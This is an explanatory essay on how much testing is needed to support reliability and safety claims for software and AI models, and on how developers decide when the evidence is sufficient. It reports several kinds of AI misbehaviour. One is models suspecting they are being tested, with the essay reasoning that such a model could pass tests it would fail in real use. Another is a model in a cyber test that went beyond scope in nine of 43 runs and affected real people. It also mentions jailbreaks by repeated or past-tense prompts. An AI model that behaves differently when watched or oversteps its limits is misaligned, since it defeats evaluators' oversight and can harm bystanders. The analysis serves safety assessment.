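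The requirement in the last column always makes the second campaign harder than the first. Even if the software fails as late as the 4,602nd test, it must then pass another 4,627. Littlewood and Wright prefer this version for safety-critical software, partly because they think a failed campaign should count against the software no matter when the failure occurs.

The assumption that a repair changes nothing is pessimistic in one way, because the developer has presumably removed a fault, but nobody knows how much that fault contributed, and it may have been very little. The assumption is too optimistic in another way, because a repair can introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules don't cover this possibility.

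### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some industries set limits far below 1 in 1,000. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even a system at this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

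For software that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of individual tests. An observer with no prior belief who has watched the software run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten that to about 114 years.

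A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe beforehand that the system will run for a million hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief and found none strong enough.

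A development method's perfect record gives only limited confidence in the next project. If the method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Several versions of a program written by separate teams are more reliable than one, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

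Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

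Combining all this evidence helps somewhat, but nowhere near enough to reach one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software may be extremely reliable, but nobody can know that it is until it has been in use for a very long time. They suggest designing the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on such software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

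### Starting from the worst defensible prior

The choice of prior matters greatly, and few assessors can justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only the part they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the worst answer after testing. Before any tests, the same approach gives the worst-case bound x + y − xy for an expert who states a single number.

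*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how many more tests this caution can require. It keeps only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges for the chance of failure per use: up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The number of failure-free tests needed for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 uses then rises from 4,602 to 46,861. With other ranges, and other requirements that the uniform prior also meets after 4,602 tests, the number is between about 39,000 and 52,000.

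In this example, the worst prior puts the whole probability of the top range at a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, rather than at certain failure. Software with a much higher rate would have been unlikely to pass all the tests, and software with a lower rate would fail less often afterwards.

A single failure can make the claim impossible to support. In the worst case, all the software in the best range is perfect, so a failure rules out that whole range. All the remaining software may then be at the upper end of the middle range. If the failure rate there is above roughly 1 in 4,600, the chance of getting through the next 46 uses stays below the required 99%, however many further tests the software passes.

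That seems harsh for software that has passed a million tests and failed one. Salako and Muhammad reply that the result is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs allow, so the remedy is to find evidence for stronger beliefs. Stronger beliefs make a large difference. Bishop and colleagues' expert, who was 99% confident of a low failure rate from the start, needed only 50 successful trials to get a useful bound. By contrast, the three ranges taken from the uniform prior imply a 99.99% chance, before any testing, that the software's failure rate is worse than 1 in 10,000. So the tenfold increase shouldn't be read as the usual effect of caution.

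### When more successes lower confidence

All the calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked what happens if an assessor slightly doubts this. Their model adds one parameter, the probability that a failure follows a failure. When this probability is higher than the ordinary failure probability, successes and failures come in runs.

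In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first. Software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million. This could happen in practice if all the tests are too easy, or if whoever checks the results can't recognise a failure.

A simplified version of their calculation shows the effect. The claim is that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and before testing the assessor believes that there is

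- a 75% chance that the tests are independent and the software fails 1 time in 100,000;
- a 20% chance that the tests are independent and it fails 1 time in 10,000;
- a 5% chance that it fails 1 time in 10,000 and every test has the same outcome.

| Tests passed without a failure | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |
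| 1,000,000 | 0.07% |

Confidence rises at first as the software passes tests, because bad software would probably have failed an independent test by then. But even good software should fail about ten times in a million tests, so if it passes them all, the best remaining explanation is that the tests can't reveal failures.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) proves that, under its assumptions, worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation between tests and none to the software being perfect. If the assessor is instead 70% confident that the software has no faults and gives a 5% chance to positive correlation, worst-case confidence rises and levels off at about 93%.

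A few failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out the possibility that every test has the same outcome. Later successes then count as evidence again, although the developer needs many more of them. A developer with a long perfect record should therefore check that the tests can detect a failure, for example by planting known failures.

### Rare failures in language models

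A failure rate that would be excellent for reactor software can be poor for a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. ChatGPT has reportedly received more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

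To be 95% confident of fewer than one failure a day on average, a developer would need about 7.5 billion tests without a failure. That is three days of ChatGPT's traffic, whereas the aircraft engineers needed millennia of testing. But a person or an automated judge would have to assess all 7.5 billion answers correctly, and an automated judge that misses one kind of harmful answer will miss it every time.

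Researchers have been looking for ways to get by with fewer tests. Counting passes wastes information, because a refusal counts the same whether the model had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a billion chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led by Anthropic, used those underlying chances to predict failures that had not yet happened:

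1. They wrote many prompts of one kind, such as attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. For each prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. They fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts one would need to see a score that high.
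4. They extended the line to predict the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the most dangerous prompt, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Getting within a factor of ten is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error that size is large when a safety claim has a fixed limit. The forecasts also came without a measure of uncertainty, so they can't directly support a statement such as "95% confidence that the risk is below p". The researchers checked predictions only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold extrapolation.

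Liu and colleagues focus on a single prompt. Their program pauses while the model is writing many answers at once, groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful, and makes more copies of the promising ones in the rare groups. Each copy carries a smaller weight, which keeps the final estimate correct on average. Ordinary sampling might need a million answers to measure a 1 in 100,000 event reliably, and this method spends less of that effort on harmless answers. The method can't measure how often real users will send that prompt or a worse one.

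For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, using small models with one to four layers. Some methods found no example of the event and returned zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. Another tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu argue that an overestimate may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic risks, but not when false alarms have serious consequences.

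### Which assumptions fail for AI models

The reactor's simulator could generate emergencies in realistic proportions. AI developers can approximate real use by sampling past conversations or running a small beta test, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But a set of hacking challenges or dangerous chemistry questions is not a random sample of what people will ask. Such tests can show what a model can do, but the number passed can't be used in the formula. People also find new uses for a more capable model, so even a perfect sample of last year's conversations may miss the uses that matter.

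The independence of test results is also doubtful, especially for agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives two reasons: each step depends on the ones before it, and safety layers that share the same underlying model can fail together. An agent that safely completes a 1,000-step task has therefore not passed 1,000 independent tests. A chatbot that safely answers the same prompt 1,000 times hasn't either, if the claim is about prompts in general.

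The formula also holds only if the system stays the same. Developers change a model's instructions, give it new tools and retrain it, sometimes because a test revealed a problem. Littlewood and Wright's rules assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is harder to defend for a neural network than for a corrected line of code, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it. Restarting the test count after each change would avoid relying on tests of a different model, but it would bring back the problem of developers who retest until they pass.

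Attackers undermine the calculation more directly, because they search for the failures that random tests rarely find. They can also keep trying. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing dangerous instructions, someone who sends it 299 times has a 95% chance of getting them. The developer's figure of 299 tests comes from the same formula. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk over many attempts could be high even when no single prompt worked often. They did not study attackers who learn from each refusal. Once such an attacker finds a prompt that works, other people can copy it.

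Language models also differ from reactor software in that they can suspect an emergency is simulated. According to the newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, researchers who translated the internal states of Claude models into words found signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. The article also cites the system card for the model Mythos (the report that accompanies the model), which says that in 29% of evaluations Mythos privately considers whether it is being tested.

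If a model can tell tests from real use that often, the tests are not a fair sample of real use, though suspicion alone doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises 29% of them, always behaves well in those, and is no more likely to recognise the tests it would otherwise fail. The developer can then discard 29% of the passes and run about 6,500 tests instead of 4,603. But the scenarios that tempt a model to do something terrible are probably also the easiest to recognise as tests. If the model recognises every test it would otherwise fail, and behaves well in those, it will pass every test however often it fails in real use, and more tests of the same kind can't justify any more confidence.

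## When more assurance work is worth doing

A shortfall in confidence is a reason not to release a system yet, but it doesn't necessarily mean the developer should gather more evidence.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a safety argument. They list four ways to deal with one:

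- **Change the design**, for example by adding a hardware backup when nobody can show with enough confidence that the software is safe.
- **Change the operation**, for example by limiting the conditions in which people use the system.
- **Change the argument**, for example by adding an independent source of evidence.
- **Gather more evidence**, for example by testing more of the software's functions.

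A new design or a limit on use changes what the developer has to show. Producing new arguments and evidence is assurance work, which can be expensive. Engineers spent 100 person-years on safety assurance for a Paris railway system with about 20,000 lines of safety-critical code (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*).

### What a test is worth

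Information is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. Ronald Howard set out the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. With Howard's numbers, knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because it makes far more difference to what the company should bid.

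The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a safety test, a board can calculate it in four steps:

1. Find the best choice without the test, and its expected gain.
2. For each possible result, update confidence in the safety claim and find the best choice.
3. Average the gains from those choices, weighted by how likely each result is.
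4. Subtract the gain from step 1.

If the answer is more than the test would cost, including the cost of delay, the board should order the test.

Suppose that, compared with withholding the system, deploying it gains 1 unit if the safety claim is true and loses 50 if it is false. These gains and losses set the confidence threshold for deployment at 50/51, or 98.04%. The available test passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones.

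If the board starts with 95% confidence, releasing the system immediately would gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 on average, so without a test it should withhold the system and gain nothing. If it tests the system and releases it only after a pass, it gains

0.95 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.65

so the test is worth 0.65. If one unit is $10 million, the board should pay up to $6.5 million for it. The value of the same test is very different at other starting points:

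| Confidence before the test | After a pass | After a failure | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.4% | 7.7% | Withhold | 0 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 51.4% | Withhold | 0.65 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 84.6% | Release | 0.40 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 98.2% | Release | 0 |

At 60%, the board would withhold the system even after a pass, so running this test alone would waste money. The developer should change the system, find a better test or withhold the system.

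By this calculation, a board that is 99.9% confident the system is safe should release it even after a failed safety test, because 98% of failures would be false alarms. Few boards would do that in practice, and one that refuses probably doesn't believe its own 99.9% figure or thinks the possible loss is greater than 50.

In the 99% row, confidence is already high enough for release, but the test is still worth 0.40 because a failure would change the decision. Reaching the threshold is therefore not enough reason to stop testing. The test is worth the most, 0.83, when confidence is exactly at the threshold, and it has some value anywhere between about 84% and 99.89%.

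These results depend on guesses about the test. If it passed more than about 36% of unsafe systems instead of the assumed 10%, a pass would no longer justify release at 95% confidence, and the test would be worthless at that level too.

The stopping rule in Assurance 2.0 also depends on whether any remaining doubt could change the decision, but a value-of-information calculation accounts for how likely that change is, how much it would matter and what the work costs.

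### A series of tests, and faults that developers can repair

A test that is worthless alone may be valuable as part of a series. A board at 60% confidence would reach 99.3% after two passes, provided the two tests are independent of each other for safe and for unsafe systems alike. Planning for two tests, and releasing only if the system passes both, is worth

0.6 × 0.95² × 1 − 0.4 × 0.10² × 50 = 0.34

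The developer can stop if the system fails the first test, so the plan takes 1.61 tests on average. The plan is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.21, but a developer who judged each test separately would never run the first one.

A series of tests can also change the decision when initial confidence is 99.9%. Two failures would lower confidence to about 76%, and the board should then withhold the system. But two failures are so unlikely that the option of running a second test after a failure is worth only 0.04.

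A failed test may also show engineers what to repair. Suppose that, at 99.9% confidence, they can investigate any failure, determine whether the system is unsafe and, if so, fix it. Nine times in 10,000, the test then lets them turn a loss of 50 into a gain of 1. That makes the test worth about 0.046, minus the cost of investigating many false alarms.

At 60% initial confidence, most test failures occur because the system is unsafe, so the result depends on how well repairs work. If a repair makes an unsafe system safe nine times out of ten, confidence after a failure and a repair is about 91%, and passing an independent second test raises it to 98.9%. The board could then release the system. Under Littlewood and Wright's more pessimistic assumption that the repair changes nothing, confidence would be only 44% after passing the second test. In that case, the developer needs evidence about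 the repair before it is worth testing the system again.

Developers don't always have time to fix the faults they find. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation programme, argues that an evaluation is valuable only if it leads to a repair that wouldn't have happened without it. The firm received findings every fortnight but changed the live system only three times. After one update, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. This suggests that the firm could find faults faster than it could fix them, although the pattern would have looked the same if it had chosen to bundle many repairs into a few updates. If engineers already have a backlog of known faults, money may be better spent on fixing those than on another evaluation.

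*From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decisions. A test of how well a coding agent handles one kind of debugging may only help engineers improve it, while a test for a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch. Each additional evaluation also makes the overall results harder to interpret. Before running a test, a developer can therefore write down what it would do after a pass and after a failure. If it would do the same thing in both cases, including making the same repairs, it has no reason to run the test for this decision.

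### Which evidence adds most

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence partly by how well it discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this comes from I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing in the Second World War:

log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Unlike Keynes's measure, it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the claim was beforehand, so two assessors can agree on the weight of a test result while disagreeing about how safe the system is. They do have to consider what they would expect to see if the claim were false.

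Good's measure is also the amount by which evidence raises the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, a pass in the example scores log(0.95/0.10) = 0.98, and a failure scores log(0.05/0.90) = −1.26. The threshold is odds of 50 to 1, a logarithm of 1.70. The earlier results then become simple sums:

- At 60%, the starting point is 0.18, and a pass brings it to only 1.15.
- At 95%, the starting point is 1.28, and a pass brings it to 2.26.
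- At 99.9%, the starting point is 3.00, and a failure leaves it at 1.74.

A developer at 60% confidence therefore needs evidence with a total weight of at least 1.52. Evidence of the same weight can differ in value. Passing the test has the same weight at 60% and at 95% confidence, but the test is worth running only at 95%.

The best evidence for a safety claim is evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. A developer who wants to release a system may be tempted to choose tests the system would pass even if it were unsafe. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes a method for countering this confirmation bias, in which developers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

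Once a system has passed one kind of test several times, another pass is expected, so different evidence usually adds more. In an example similar to one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's, tests would give 90% confidence that software fails less than 1 time in 1,000, if the assumptions behind the tests are true. There is a 10% chance that they aren't, perhaps because the tests don't resemble real use. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false in that case, so confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Even endless testing of the same kind could raise it only to 90%, because it wouldn't reduce the doubt about the assumptions.

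Now suppose the developer also has a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. The proof would settle the matter if the specification captured what engineers really wanted, and there is a 10% chance that it doesn't. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the claim can be false only if the specification is wrong and either the tests' assumptions are wrong too or the tests were misleading by chance:

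0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.019

Confidence rises to 98.1%, just above the threshold in the earlier example. But Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the assumptions to be related, since people who misunderstood how others would use a system may also have misunderstood what it should do. If the chance that both sets of assumptions are false is 5% instead of 1%, confidence is only 94.5%. The two lines of evidence can also conflict, because a single failure in testing can disprove the claim that the program has no faults.

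More data can make an estimate more precise without correcting a bias in the sample. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald, the statistician whose worst-case rule Jeffrey criticised, noticed that the data came only from planes that had survived. Planes hit in the engine had mostly not come back, so the engine needed the armour. Inspecting another thousand returning planes would have made the figures more precise but still left out the planes that were lost.

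### Checking a test before running it

A developer can also make a test stricter, which could be more useful than repeating it. The test in the main example passes 10% of unsafe systems. If it passed fewer than about 3%, one pass would justify release even at 60% confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with their Bayesian network for software testing, in which the program and the test oracle come from the same specification. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the program also has a 99% chance of being correct. If it isn't, the program's chance falls to 50% and the oracle is almost certainly bad.

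Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check on whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it meets the informal requirements. Such a check would probably succeed if the specification is correct (95%) and probably fail if it isn't (20% chance of success). If the developers go on to testing only after the specification passes this check, the results improve:

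| | Without requiring the check | After a successful check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Chance that a correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Confidence in the program after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence in the program after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The check raises the weight of a pass, by Good's measure, from 0.47 to 0.87. This makes the same test almost twice as informative, even though the check does not examine the program.

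The published inputs don't quite produce these results. Bloomfield and Rushby's table gives an incorrect program a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is bad, but the first row matches about 86%. With 30%, the check would reduce an incorrect program's chance of passing from 13.7% to 7.6%. Either way, the check cuts the chance by roughly half or more. In a real project, the benefit would depend on how often specifications are wrong and how well the check detects the errors.

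An AI developer might take a comparable step by testing an automated judge on known harmful answers before using it to grade a million others.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A safety case may have dozens of defeaters, and a team can't investigate them all at once. Barrett and colleagues propose starting with those that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes if they turned out to be correct. A major redesign could make work on smaller doubts irrelevant. They rank the remaining defeaters by the score

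(W_P × probability + W_I × impact) / (W_E × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is correct. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is a judgement from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the three weights (the W's).

They apply this to the two defeaters in the cyber fragment, using hypothetical numbers and setting all weights to 1. Refuting the defeater against detection would raise confidence in the main claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one against removal instead would raise it to 20%.

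| | Novel attacks go unnoticed for weeks | Executives ignore the shutdown protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the defeater is correct | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact of refuting it | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort to investigate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate the doubt about detection first. But almost any formula would rank it first, because it is more likely to be correct, has more impact and takes less effort to investigate, so the example doesn't show whether this formula is a good one.

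The formula adds probability and impact, so a defeater that is probably correct scores well even if refuting it would hardly matter. The doubt about detection would still score 1.25 and come first if its impact were zero. The weight on effort divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A team with few resources, which Barrett and colleagues suggest may be more sensitive to effort, therefore couldn't reorder its list by changing this weight.

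A value-of-information ranking would begin with the release decision. If release requires 95% confidence in the main claim, refuting both defeaters wouldn't be enough, because it would raise confidence only to about 28%. Confirming one could still be useful, because the developer would then know what to fix. If novel attacks do go unnoticed, for example, Barrett and colleagues suggest reducing the system's ability to cause them. And if setting up an independent authority over shutdowns costs less than finding out whether executives would resist a shutdown, the developer might as well set it up without investigating.

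The two rankings can disagree when a system is close to the threshold. Suppose a board is 97% confident that a system is safe, with a 2% chance that fault A makes it unsafe and a 1% chance that fault B does. The gains and losses are the same as before, so the threshold is 98.04%. Ruling out fault A would raise confidence to 98.98%, enough for release, and an investigation that settles whether A is present is worth 0.47. Ruling out fault B would raise confidence only to 97.98%, so investigating B alone is worth nothing. But if investigating B takes a third of the effort of investigating A, Barrett and colleagues' formula ranks B first.

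Their approach makes more sense when any confirmed defeater would stop the release or force the developer to take a running system offline. The team then wants to find a real problem as quickly as possible, and if the doubts are independent, the best order is by probability divided by effort, highest first. With the numbers in the table, investigating detection first takes an average of 0.80 units of effort to confirm a defeater or refute both, compared with 1.01 for the opposite order. The formula approximates this rule when the impacts are small compared with the probabilities.

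Both methods are harder to use when doubts depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues note that one evaluation might help settle two defeaters, or that fixing one problem might make another irrelevant. They leave a method for such cases to future work.

### Gaps that a developer can leave open

No developer can close every assurance deficit, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that it would often be possible to "go on forever generating additional evidence". They judge that a developer can tolerate a deficit when the effort already spent on it reflects the risk it poses. To justify stopping, the developer argues either that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that it would do little to weaken the rest of the safety argument.

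In one hypothetical example, the word processor that engineers used to write an insulin pump's design document might have corrupted the text. The developers don't need to investigate this possibility, because nobody has reported such a problem and tests of the finished pump would reveal a serious error in the document. The tests are probably the better reason, because people may not notice or report a corrupted document.

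These two reasons roughly correspond to two ways more work can fail to change a decision: the developer is unlikely to find anything bad, or wouldn't need to act on it. But whether a bad finding is unlikely enough to skip the work depends on how large the harm could be. At 99% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100 runs of the test in the main example would catch a truly unsafe system, but the test was still worth 0.40 because the possible loss was so large.

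British law also limits how much safety work employers must do. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) cites the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks to workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a nuclear safety case has to show that the operator has done so. This duty is to reduce risk, whereas the proposed principle is to be as confident as reasonably practicable. An extra study that raises confidence from 98% to 99% reduces risk only if somebody would act differently because of it. Someone applying the confidence principle might ask for the study anyway, while an engineer concerned with risk might spend the money on a backup.

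### Learning from a limited release

Some evidence is available only from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between how AI models perform in tests before deployment and in the world. Testing can't anticipate every failure, and some harms appear only after release. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A developer could release a system to a few users, watch what happens and then decide whether to release it more widely.

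Unlike a laboratory test, a limited release can hurt people if the system is unsafe. Suppose a trial carries 2% of the gains and losses of a full release and is as informative as the test in the main example. At 95% confidence, the trial's expected loss is 0.02 × 1.55 = 0.03, so it is still worth about 0.62. At 60%, the expected loss is 0.39, and a trial without problems would raise confidence only to 93.4%, so the developer would be exposing people to a system that it would withhold whatever the result. A limited release is therefore a poor way to address very low confidence, unless it is the first step in a longer series or helps engineers repair the system.

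The trial is informative only if somebody would notice the harm. If monitoring misses 80% of unsafe systems, a trial with no reported problems raises confidence only from 95% to 95.8%, and the board still can't release the system. Good gave an example of how evidence that seems to fit a claim can count against it. In one possible world there are 100 ravens, all black, and in another there are 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Each world also has a million other birds. If a bird chosen at random turns out to be a black raven, we are probably in the world with the white raven, because black ravens are about ten times as common there. Similarly, a month without a single alert fits the claim that a system is safe, but it may be more likely if the monitoring has broken.

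Developers also have to plan monitoring before release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that data on failures, operating conditions and usage may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the start. Ten reported failures mean little if nobody knows whether they came from a thousand uses or a billion. The developer should therefore decide which claim the trial has to support and record the data needed to test it.

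A trial with vetted testers may reveal ordinary mistakes, but it provides little evidence about misuse because the testers probably won't behave like criminals. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses. Before expanding a trial, the developer has to show that the next group of users will resemble the last, or treat the expansion as a new decision.

Limited release works best when harm grows with the number of users and the developer can stop it in time. Some harms meet neither condition. For example, a single user might obtain instructions for a weapon and share them, or a thief might copy the model. In the example at 95% confidence, the trial is worth running only if an unsafe system would do less than about 27% of its full damage before the developer stopped it. If the full damage could happen during the trial, the expected loss would be about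 2.5, far more than the information is worth.

A developer has another reason to wait when it can't reverse a release. It can release a withheld system later, but once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't take back the copies. Before such a release, the developer has to get its evidence from people and settings it controls, for example by letting outside experts attack the system on the developer's computers.

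## How AI developers decide that the evidence is sufficient

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on what they must establish before releasing a highly capable model. None of these policies sets a confidence threshold as a probability. Senior people at each company decide whether an argument is strong enough or a risk is acceptable.

### Three company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, such as the ability to give amateurs significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. For each, a developer should make a "strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

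The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels.

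| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top-level claim** | A "strong argument" shows that the catastrophe in question has not become significantly more likely | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level |
| **How the company expresses confidence** | In words, such as "low" and "very unlikely" | No scale; the safeguards are sufficient or not | No scale; the safety case is adequate or not |
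| **What triggers more work** | A model significantly more capable than those already analysed; also a new risk report every 3 to 6 months | A test score that suggests High capability leads to deeper evaluation, and High capability to safeguards | An "alert threshold" in early-warning tests leads to a closer assessment and a response plan |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Google's corporate governance bodies |

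Anthropic recommends strong safety arguments for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under earlier versions of the policy, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay in only two situations. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that could automate AI research. The other is when every competitor with such a model has a strong safety argument and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic can still pause at other times, but a weak safety argument doesn't oblige it to.

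Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may argue partly from "marginal risk", meaning that other companies' models would cause some of the harm anyway. This lowers the confidence it needs. In the earlier example, releasing a safe system gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses 50, and the threshold is 98.0%. If competitors would cause half of that loss regardless, Anthropic is responsible for only 25, and the threshold falls to 25/26, or 96.2%. When this argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, also have to approve the report.

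### Grading claims in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, serves as a side-claim.

Anthropic also claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. It gives four grounds, each with its own grade:

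- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

The overall grade therefore indicates more confidence than the grade for any of the four grounds beneath it. That is reasonable if the grounds are diverse in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. Suppose "unlikely" meant a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" a 35% chance. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.5%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if the strongest ground covers everything the others do, the overall probability stays at 20%.

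The four grounds are probably only partly independent, because they all concern the same company's models and methods. If earlier models had successfully hidden their misalignment, the experience with those models would be misleading too. Expressing confidence in words rather than numbers makes it harder to see how much the conclusion depends on the grounds being independent. Readers may also interpret the same words differently, as the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion did with "fair chance".

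A one-word risk rating can also reflect both the size of a risk and uncertainty about it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the report published with the models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

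It makes sense for uncertainty to raise a risk rating, because Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk includes the chance that the safety argument is wrong. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 with a correct argument and 1 in 100 with a wrong one, a drop in confidence in the argument from 99.9% to 99% raises the overall risk from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

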